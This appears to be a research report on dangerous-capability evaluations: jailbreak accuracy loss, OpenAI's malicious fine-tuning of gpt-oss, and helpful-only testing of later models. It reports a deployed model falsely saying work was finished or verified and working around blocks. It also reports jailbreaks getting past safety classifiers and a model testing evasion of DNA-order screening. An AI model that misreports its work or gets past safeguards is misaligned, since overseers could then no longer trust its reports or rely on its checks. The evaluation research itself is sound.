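The two studies agree that the choice of jailbreak matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that they call the strongest against deployed safeguards. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack. On the three models that have Anthropic's classifiers, the attack got between 92% and 100% of exchanges on 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, with an accuracy loss of less than 5%. Refining the attack to evade the classifiers better didn't increase the loss.

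Most of the other jailbreaks couldn't get past those classifiers at all, and some complex ciphers that got past them reasonably often reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The average over all 28 jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular evaluator will lose. The loss is almost zero with the best attack, but it may be far more than 7.7% for someone who has only an elaborate cipher.

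### Recall, reasoning and long tasks

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy less on questions that required recall than on questions that required reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test required by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered directly with their accuracy under the best prompt. The difference was about 1 point on WMDP biology, the multiple-choice test FAR.AI used, and about 25 points on a test of graduate-level science. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on the science test.

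With only five tests, the researchers call this pattern suggestive. Question length may also explain some of what looks like an effect of reasoning. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, their strongest configuration, reasoning added 33 points on both the science test and the cloning test, yet jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by 5.5% on science and 25% on cloning. The cloning questions were already long, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read) to a question, compared with 1,300 to 2,300 on the other tests. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the ones that added more text generally lowered accuracy more.

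Jailbreaks lowered scores much more when the model had to act as an agent. Zhu and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals couldn't affect the scores. They gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered that by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The reductions ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%.

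The researchers rightly treat this result as preliminary. The agent was supposed to work entirely in cipher but often lapsed into plain text, which a real monitor could have caught. The attack that barely lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions lowered performance much more here, apparently because it interfered with the task instructions. A determined attacker would probably adapt it to suit agents, so 40% may overstate the loss. Still, this is the only one of these figures that comes from a task resembling an extended piece of work.

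### What a jailbroken score can stand in for

The third factor changes the invented example from the start of the report. Suppose a jailbreak raises compliance from 20% to 95% on the hazardous test and leaves it at 99% on the research test. Suppose also that the tax is the same on both tests, either the 33.1% average for Haiku 4.5 or the 7.7% average for Opus 4.6.

| Version tested | Hazardous test | Research test |
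|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 12% | 49.5% |
| Jailbroken, 33.1% tax | 38% | 33% |
| Jailbroken, 7.7% tax | 53% | 46% |
| Without refusals or tax | 60% | 50% |

With the higher tax, the jailbreak reveals far more of the model's ability than the ordinary test but still misses more than a third of it. A low score on a jailbroken weak model is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe, since someone who could remove the refusals more cleanly would get better answers. With the lower tax, the jailbroken score is close to a helpful-only version's, and a better jailbreak could recover most of the difference. This holds for answering questions, but on long agentic tasks the evidence so far suggests that a jailbroken model could fall well short of a helpful-only one.

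Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in newer models, which also distorts trends. From Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, average accuracy rose by 22 points without a jailbreak and by 36 points under the jailbreaks. An evaluator who had only jailbreaks would therefore see danger growing much faster than ability. That faster growth is real for an attacker who also has only jailbreaks, because the newer model is more knowledgeable and the attack impairs it less. The 22-point rise is the better guide if an attacker steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

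All these comparisons use harmless questions put to one company's models. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses carry over to the harmful requests the jailbreaks were designed for, and they expect other model families to show the same trend, but they tested neither. They recommend that developers who argue a model is safe to release stop relying on the assumption that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

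Models seldom refuse research tasks, so jailbreaking does little on those tasks except reduce accuracy. On every harmless benchmark, jailbreaking lowered the models' average score or left it unchanged. A jailbroken model is therefore no better at research than the ordinary one. It may be considerably worse, because research requires long tasks with tool use, where jailbreaks lowered scores the most.

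## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models on August 5, 2025. It wouldn't be able to withdraw copies that people had downloaded, or add protections to them, so it wanted to know beforehand how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. As the developer, OpenAI didn't need a jailbreak to find out. It trained the model to stop refusing and to get better at skills an attacker might want.

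OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It counts as High in self-improvement if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. As released, gpt-oss-120b fell short of High in all three categories, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

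Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated how much an attacker could increase gpt-oss-120b's capability for misuse. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data, strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods to fine-tune a near-final version of the model.

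### Training for compliance and training for skill

Malicious fine-tuning had two parts. The first was a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. OpenAI had already made helpful-only versions of other models the same way.

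The second part of the fine-tuning was training in a harmful field. For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it extra biology material, some of it from experts. They put particular effort into training it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it lagged furthest behind human experts. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

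The first ingredient raises the compliance rate and the second raises ability. OpenAI published biology scores for the model at each stage, so readers can estimate how much each contributed.

### Biology

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own. One requires long written answers about creating biological threats. Another is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up but rarely write down. The other two test whether a model can explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong, using published procedures in ProtocolQA and unpublished ones from scientists' own work in TroubleshootingBench. The table gives the scores in percent, from Wallace and colleagues' published charts.

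| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The o3 column shows scores for OpenAI o3, a closed model, in a helpful-only version with browsing. The expert figures mean different things on different tests. On tacit knowledge, 80% is the score for the answers that experts chose most often. On the two troubleshooting tests, the figure is a score that only about a fifth of experts beat.

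Removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained on the long-form questions. On the other three tests, it changed the score by between −4.0 and +0.7 points. The released model rarely refused those tests, because their questions cover skills an attacker would need without mentioning an attack. So even within biology, removing safeguards raised scores much only where the questions' wording had provoked refusals.

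With the two-factor formula, an evaluator can sometimes estimate ability by dividing a score by the compliance rate. This doesn't work when both are zero, as on the long-form questions.

On the three tests without many refusals, the whole net gain came from browsing and the extra biology training. Browsing added 8.4 points on tacit knowledge, 3.1 on ProtocolQA and 0.9 on TroubleshootingBench. The biology training added 0.3, 2.6 and 1.1 on the same tests. Some of OpenAI's confidence intervals are several points wide, so the smaller differences may be noise.

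SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The extra biology training changed the scores by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. Browsing had a larger effect, from a loss of 4.0 points on virology to a gain of 7.6 on questions that only a few specialists could answer. The biology training helped a little on OpenAI's tests, two of which measure the troubleshooting it was designed to improve, but didn't help on SecureBio's. Training aimed at a test can raise the score without improving the broader skill. That may have happened here, but the differences are too small to be sure.

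### How the tuned model compared with others

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in biology, so it compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the tuned gpt-oss was less capable than o3 overall. In their text, gpt-oss leads by one point on tacit knowledge, but in their chart o3 leads by 1.2 points, and OpenAI's model card also ranks o3 first on that test. On SecureBio's tests, the two models did about equally well on average, although SecureBio found o3 more reliable and thorough across its wider assessment.

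The comparison favored gpt-oss, since o3 had browsing and no refusals but none of the extra biology training. The finding that gpt-oss still performed worse than o3 on OpenAI's tests is therefore more convincing.

OpenAI also wanted to know what the release would add beyond the open-weight models that attackers could already download. It compared the tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. The tuned gpt-oss beat the best of the three by 1.1 points on tacit knowledge, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 7.3 on TroubleshootingBench, but trailed the best by 5.3 on the long-form questions. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them.

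Even gpt-oss's small advance over the rival models is probably overestimated. OpenAI gave the rivals no browsing or malicious fine-tuning, and got past their refusals with repeated sampling and jailbreaks, which may have reduced their accuracy. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rivals.

On the long-form questions, removing refusals raised gpt-oss's score from 0% to 62.5%, but the three rival models already scored between 67% and 77%. Even a rise this large can mean little for a release decision when attackers can already get similar answers from other models.

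The researchers point out that if developers judge each release only against its rivals, a series of models could reach a dangerous level through steps that each look small. The researchers recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity gives a cleaner view of the second ingredient, because gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests in the first place.

The training produced very little improvement. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 points lower than o3. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where a successful attack takes a series of linked steps. No model completed an attack on any of them unaided.

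Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the scores, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful solutions or having it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four points. Browsing barely helped either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and what it found online helped it make progress in only 4%.

An attacker could also keep trying. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each one. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on their own computers, but probably not for an intruder who needs to stay unnoticed on a live system.

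Most of the failures came from wasting time on long-running commands, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that practice at hacking added so little.

The o3 comparison was useful only briefly. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

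### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method before the release, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

METR published an account of its part in the review in October 2025. OpenAI had shown it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model, on which the company had tried the method first. METR and the other reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days.

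METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to distinguish failures caused by refusals from failures of ability. OpenAI's response included scores for the version with only its refusals removed. Without those scores, nobody outside the company could tell how much each of the two ingredients contributed to the biology gains.

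Several other recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. It was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using on which o3 hadn't beaten the experts, so a model's score on it might decide whether the model counted as High. OpenAI fixed an earlier version of the test that had overestimated models' performance, retested all the models and trained gpt-oss on material more like the test. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures aren't online for a model to have memorised. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of the 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones, and partly addressed the sixth.

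OpenAI turned down some of the reviewers' other ideas. One was to score closed models with refusals counted as zero, then see how much of the lost score an open model's answers could recover. OpenAI replied that, in its biology tests, closed models refused only on the long-form questions, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the scores, but not whether the scores were low enough.

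METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Outside testers have since had more direct access. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let SecureBio test a "railfree", or helpful-only, version alongside the launch candidate, as SecureBio describes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

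### Greenblatt's dissent on biology

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought OpenAI's tests and its choice of reviewers were reasonable, but he didn't accept that the results ruled out High capability in biology. When gpt-oss came out, he estimated about a 25% chance that it would turn out to meet the High threshold, and a 35% chance for o3. If o3 might meet the threshold, the fact that gpt-oss scored below it is weak evidence that gpt-oss is safe.

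He agreed that gpt-oss was probably not much better than other open models at helping someone cause biological harm. But he thought the absolute risk mattered more, since developers who compare themselves only with each other can end up in a race to the bottom. He roughly estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run.

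Greenblatt also doubted that OpenAI's filtering of the training data had much effect. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but the model didn't seem noticeably worse at biology than similar models, even in virology. Wallace and colleagues found much the same when they compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini whose refusals they had removed. o4-mini's biology data had not been cut in this way, so they took the result as a sign that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the missing data. However, they also list extra training on the filtered documents as a possible way to raise the model's capability further.

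The best evidence against Greenblatt's 25% figure is ProtocolQA, where even the fine-tuned model scored 28.2%, well below the median expert's 42%. But METR couldn't find out how OpenAI weighed that shortfall, and the tests don't measure whether the shortfall would stop a novice in a real laboratory. The results are much stronger evidence that gpt-oss added little to what was already available than that it was below a threshold OpenAI hasn't published.

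### The category that got no extra training

OpenAI's framework tracks three categories, but the company trained gpt-oss as an attacker would in only two, biology and cybersecurity. It saw a plausible chance that fine-tuning could take the model to High in those fields, but no such chance in the third, AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model wasn't close to High there, and that they expected further fine-tuning to add little because the model's main training had already included many software engineering and research tasks.

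OpenAI therefore tested self-improvement without extra training in the field. Its model card describes three tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix reported problems in real software. In the second test, it has to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees. In PaperBench, it has to replicate published AI research from scratch. OpenAI used ten papers for PaperBench and didn't allow browsing. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI ran its self-improvement tests on both the released model and the version with refusals removed.

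| Category | Refusals removed | Browsing | Extra training in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not on PaperBench | No |

The gpt-oss models did respectably for their size. They came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing OpenAI's code changes. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, 68.1% for o4-mini and 69.1% for o3.

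Leaving out the extra training was defensible for the decision OpenAI had to make. It needed to know whether the model could reach High, and if the model was as far below that level as the company believed, a few more points on PaperBench wouldn't have changed the answer. But a few points can matter when comparing a model's danger with its research usefulness, because that comparison depends on the size of each score. In biology, the extra training and browsing also added only a few points.

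Malicious fine-tuning raised the average score on OpenAI's four biology tests by about 21 points. Removing refusals contributed about 15 of those points, all from the long-form questions, and browsing and biology training contributed the other 6. On the other three tests, removing refusals lowered the average by 1.4 points, while browsing and biology training raised it by 5.5. Comparing the tuned biology scores with the research scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of refusals, because OpenAI also did work on biology that it didn't do for research.

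Similar work might also have raised the research scores, which are sensitive to how a model is set up. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) starts from the fact that gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's tests but only 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In the leaderboard runs, the model made 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the testers hadn't given it. When Mavrin gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b the tools and message format it appeared to have been trained with, it scored 60.4%, almost exactly OpenAI's published 60.7%. He didn't rerun the larger model, so his explanation of its 36-point gap is a plausible inference.

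That gap is larger than the effect of removing refusals on three of the four biology tests, and it has no obvious connection to refusals. Comparing OpenAI's best biology score with the leaderboard's software score would mean comparing the model at its best with the same model using its tools poorly. OpenAI's own research scores don't have this problem, since the company knew which tools and format the model had trained with. It also used the highest reasoning setting on PaperBench, as it did for malicious fine-tuning. That setting matters, since gpt-oss-120b scored only 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified at low effort.

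OpenAI did not train the model further on research tasks. The cyber results are the closest guide to what that training might have achieved, and they suggest a small gain. Like research engineering, the cyber challenges require a model to work through a long task with software tools, and training on 264 practice challenges hardly improved its score. OpenAI seems to have been right that, on cyber tasks, the model had already learned most of what such training could teach.

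The cyber failures also leave room for a larger gain in research scores, because poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early would hold a model back on PaperBench as well. Wallace and colleagues say that their agent software was simple, and that more elaborate systems, which track the work and delegate parts of it, have improved results elsewhere. Such software could raise research scores without changing the model's weights.

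OpenAI tested its expectation by doing the training in cybersecurity but not in AI self-improvement, and METR's review covered only the two categories in which OpenAI had done the training. This unequal effort probably makes gpt-oss look somewhat more dangerous relative to its research usefulness than equal effort would have. The cyber results suggest that the bias is a few points rather than tens of points, but OpenAI would have had to train a research version to find out.

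## Claude Mythos 5: which tests used the helpful-only version

Anthropic tested different versions of Claude Mythos 5 in different subjects, choosing between them mainly by whether the model would refuse the test. OpenAI also varied its model by subject, giving gpt-oss extra training in biology and hacking but not in AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on June 9, covers both Mythos 5 and its more heavily filtered counterpart, Claude Fable 5.

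Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model "without safeguards", meaning that the filters are off. Mythos 5 still has its trained refusals. The helpful-only snapshot is a separate, earlier version without those refusals.

| Evidence | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Expert red teaming on weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Uplift trials on weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
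| Automated tests on novel biology | Final Mythos 5 |
| Tabletop exercise on harmless biology | Final Mythos 5 |
| Cyber tests | Final Mythos 5, filters off |
| Automated AI research tasks | Final Mythos 5 |
| Everyday use by Anthropic staff | Near-final version |
| METR's software tasks | Pre-release snapshot |

Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the helpful-only snapshot with the final model, but that it would "expect its risk-relevant capabilities to have been broadly similar". That is a reasonable guess, but the snapshot was earlier and trained differently, and fine-tuning that removes refusals has made some open models write worse answers. If the final model was more capable, the weapons results are a little too low. Anthropic could have checked by running both versions on one of its several tests that neither would refuse.

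For the cyber tests, Anthropic turned off the filters but kept the trained refusals, which seem to have made little difference. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws, Mythos 5 caused at least one crash in 99.4% of tasks, so it can't have refused more than 0.6% of them outright. The filters would have made a much larger difference. Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5, but that model's filters send flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of trials on a test of writing working exploits for the Firefox browser, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5.

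### Tests that openly ask for help with weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the first. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but this was much less clear than for previous models.

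In red teaming, specialists tried to get as much help as possible with every stage of a hypothetical attack, then rated how much the model had added. They can't rate help that a model declines to give, so they needed the helpful-only snapshot. Two biology experts rated the model as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Chemistry experts put its help at or near specialist level in a few areas. Both groups also found serious faults. The model's first plans were too optimistic, and it gave figures with the same confidence whether it had looked them up or made them up.

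Anthropic ran two uplift trials. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Participants generally judged the uplift moderate, and Anthropic found that the model users had a significant advantage over the internet-only group, though three people are too few to measure its size precisely.

In the biology trial, five teams each had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. Anthropic doesn't describe any teams working without the model, so the trial can't show how much the five teams would have achieved without it.

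The automated tests on known weapons included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 0.57, a difference too small to mean anything. The expert average was 0.221. When Anthropic updated the test's software in September, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order even though neither model had changed.

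Two longer virology tasks required the model to plan a complex process from start to finish. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first and 0.91 on the second, and Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on the first task. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and doesn't believe the model became less capable. So a score can understate a model's capability even with refusals removed. A third test measured whether the model could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten targets.

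Anthropic gives no scores for the final model on these tests, so nobody outside the company can tell how much its refusals would have lowered the scores. Models in earlier studies almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even on topics they wouldn't write about, so the virology score may have been about the same on either version. Refusals would probably have lowered the DNA-screening score more, because three leading models refused a similar task in *ABC-Bench* on every attempt.

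### Novel biology on the final model

Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on the automated tests relevant to new weapons. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unexplained experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had already given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology.

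Mythos 5 made eight attempts. Its average score beat 75% of the human participants on design and more than 90% on prediction, and one attempt produced a better design than any participant's. In the second test, it had to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It had the highest median score of any model in all five sets of conditions.

Tasks like these are routine in drug development and don't suggest a weapon, so the final model had no reason to refuse them. Anthropic considers the skills necessary but far from sufficient for designing a dangerous new agent. Failing these tests would therefore have been good evidence that Mythos 5 was below the second threshold, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it was above.

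Removing refusals can't raise scores on harmless biology tests like these, but more resources can, so a developer could underestimate a model even if it never refuses. In the standard RNA test, each model had two hours of computing time and a million tokens. When Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 improved on every measure except its predictions across the full set of sequences.

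### Sixteen hours on a crop disease

The tabletop exercise, whose task was entirely beneficial, gave Anthropic its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be near the second threshold. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, including two world-leading experts in the relevant field, and the other three were general microbiologists.

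Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, or 72.5 on average. Anthropic counts the 16 hours as two days. That makes the teams about 36 times faster if the estimate is for a pair of people, or 18 times faster if it is for one person.

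Either figure would be remarkable, but both depend on the graders' guess about how teams would perform without the model, because none attempted the task that way. A trial with unaided teams would have measured the time saved and shown whether specialists normally beat generalists at this task.

Anthropic thinks the ranking suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams are very few to support that conclusion. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's reading, but the test could easily have missed a modest specialist advantage. Each team also included someone skilled at using language models, and an ordinary biologist with a subscription would not have that help.

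The exercise still shows how to gauge a dangerous skill through a task that no model refuses, because planning a defence against an engineered disease takes much of the same reading, design and troubleshooting as planning an attack. Anthropic's closest decision about weapons concerned the second threshold. It lists the tabletop exercise, the gene therapy test and the red teaming as its strongest evidence for crossing that threshold. Only the red teaming used the helpful-only snapshot, so the decision depended heavily on tests of harmless biology.

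The tabletop teams probably used the final model, though Anthropic isn't entirely consistent about this. It first says they used the final model because refusals weren't a problem, and it leaves the tabletop exercise out of a later list of tests that used the helpful-only snapshot. But when it introduces its human-run biology tests as a group, it writes that participants "generally" used the snapshot.

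### The same exercise on later models

Anthropic kept most of this division in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It again used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for red teaming and for several scores on the automated tests of known weapons, and the final model for Dyno's tests. The card repeats that participants in the human-run tests generally used the helpful-only snapshot, but it no longer lists the tabletop exercise as using the final model. Before giving these details, the card states that every evaluation in that part used the final snapshot. That contradicts the more detailed account, which is more believable.

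The uncertainty matters because the tabletop result changed. Five teams worked on the same rice problem, and this time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely close the gap but specialists keep a modest edge, because they notice small technical problems and can suggest alternatives.

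Chance could explain the difference from June because there were so few teams. The teams might also have used the final model in June and a helpful-only snapshot in September. The September card doesn't make clear which version they used.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9 and are again one underlying model with different filters, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes the tabletop results from the new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had replaced the rice problem with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second believed they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model.

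Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the plans that teams had produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Because the tasks were different, comparing the 15 days with the 72.5 days from June doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 helps less than Mythos 5 did. Generalists had clearly won in June, but this time a team with a specialist in these viruses wrote the highest-rated report. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

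The results Mowshowitz quotes don't identify the version the teams used, so they don't show whether Anthropic kept its June division for Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what kind of result would have crossed it. A count of working days is hard to act on without a limit set beforehand. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability before it happened.

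### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI also used both a version without refusals and harmless tests when it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of four exercises. In one, OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a "railfree" (helpful-only) model. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, to see whether the model would reveal sensitive information or devise new biological threats. They found it weak at combining known ideas into new threats. Anthropic's red teamers had reached a similar view of Mythos 5.

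The other three exercises contain nothing obviously dangerous. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model has to predict whether experiments will support particular hypotheses. In another, it has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, with accuracy and novelty marked separately. OpenAI included this exercise out of concern that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

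The last exercise, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work on three benign organisms that stand in for dangerous ones. The model has to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what level of performance would be concerning.

In the passages that Turner quotes, OpenAI specifies the railfree model only for the expert exercise. It describes the laboratory simulation as a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and names no version for the other two tests. The version should matter little for these three, since they contain almost nothing that a model would refuse to do.

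### What a harmless task can replace

With a harmless stand-in task, nobody has to build a helpful-only model or worry about it leaking, and the score applies to the model people will actually use. An outsider could run the same test on a public product, provided that no filter wrongly flags it as dangerous.

It is hard to know whether the harmless task measures the dangerous skill. The Mythos 5 card allows a rough check, because Anthropic also ran several beneficial biology tests on the final model. The table compares three of them with the virology test, which Anthropic ran on the helpful-only snapshot. All scores are percentages.

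| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 56 | 57 | 47 |
| Fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| Working out function from biological structure | 87.2 | 81.6 | 79.0 |
| Data problems that human experts couldn't solve | 46.1 | 29.6 | 40.0 |

The harmless test of fixing laboratory protocols ranks the three models in the same order as the virology test, with gaps of similar size, so its scores alone would have given much the same comparison. The test on biological structure puts Mythos 5 clearly ahead, and Mythos Preview drops from first place to last on the test of unsolved data problems. The choice of harmless test therefore affects the comparison, though three models are too few to show which test is the best guide.

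Harmless tasks also leave out parts of an attack. In the biology uplift trial, the teams found the model most useful for delivery and less useful for acquiring and producing the agent. Red teamers praised its help with secrecy and procurement. A plan to protect rice tests none of these. A model might do well at the science but help little with the rest, or the reverse.

A harmless test could also overstate the danger if a developer had removed hazardous knowledge from the training data. If OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's biology data had worked well, the model might have lacked facts an attacker needs but still been good at ordinary laboratory problems. To find that gap, evaluators would have to ask about those facts directly, and a safety-trained model may refuse to answer.

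Harmless tasks suit the second threshold, developing a new weapon, better than the first, helping a novice with a known one. Developing a new weapon requires general research skill, which an evaluator can test on rice or gene therapy. Helping a novice depends more on specific dangerous information, which has no harmless equivalent. Anthropic's division of tests between the model versions broadly follows this pattern. One exception is its biology uplift trial, which concerned new weapons but used the helpful-only snapshot because the task was openly harmful.

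### AI research on the ordinary model

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met neither condition. It based this mainly on the experience of its staff, who had used the model extensively before its release and didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones.

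Anthropic sampled 886 everyday uses of a near-final version of the model and had Claude search them for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it told a colleague that a software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error, and then undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

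Anthropic describes five groups of errors, and none consists of refusals. The sample could miss some refusals because staff may not ask for things they expect a model to decline. But if refusals had often interfered with their work, this search would probably have found them. The search also had to use the ordinary model, because the threshold concerns how much AI actually contributes to the company's research, and a helpful-only version that nobody uses for daily work couldn't show that.

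Anthropic also used a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 157.32 to 165.39. The best snapshot of Mythos Preview had scored 158.91, and their confidence intervals overlap. Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether progress was accelerating, and found that Mythos 5 was about as far above the older trend as Mythos Preview had been. The index measures general capability, so it is only indirect evidence about research.

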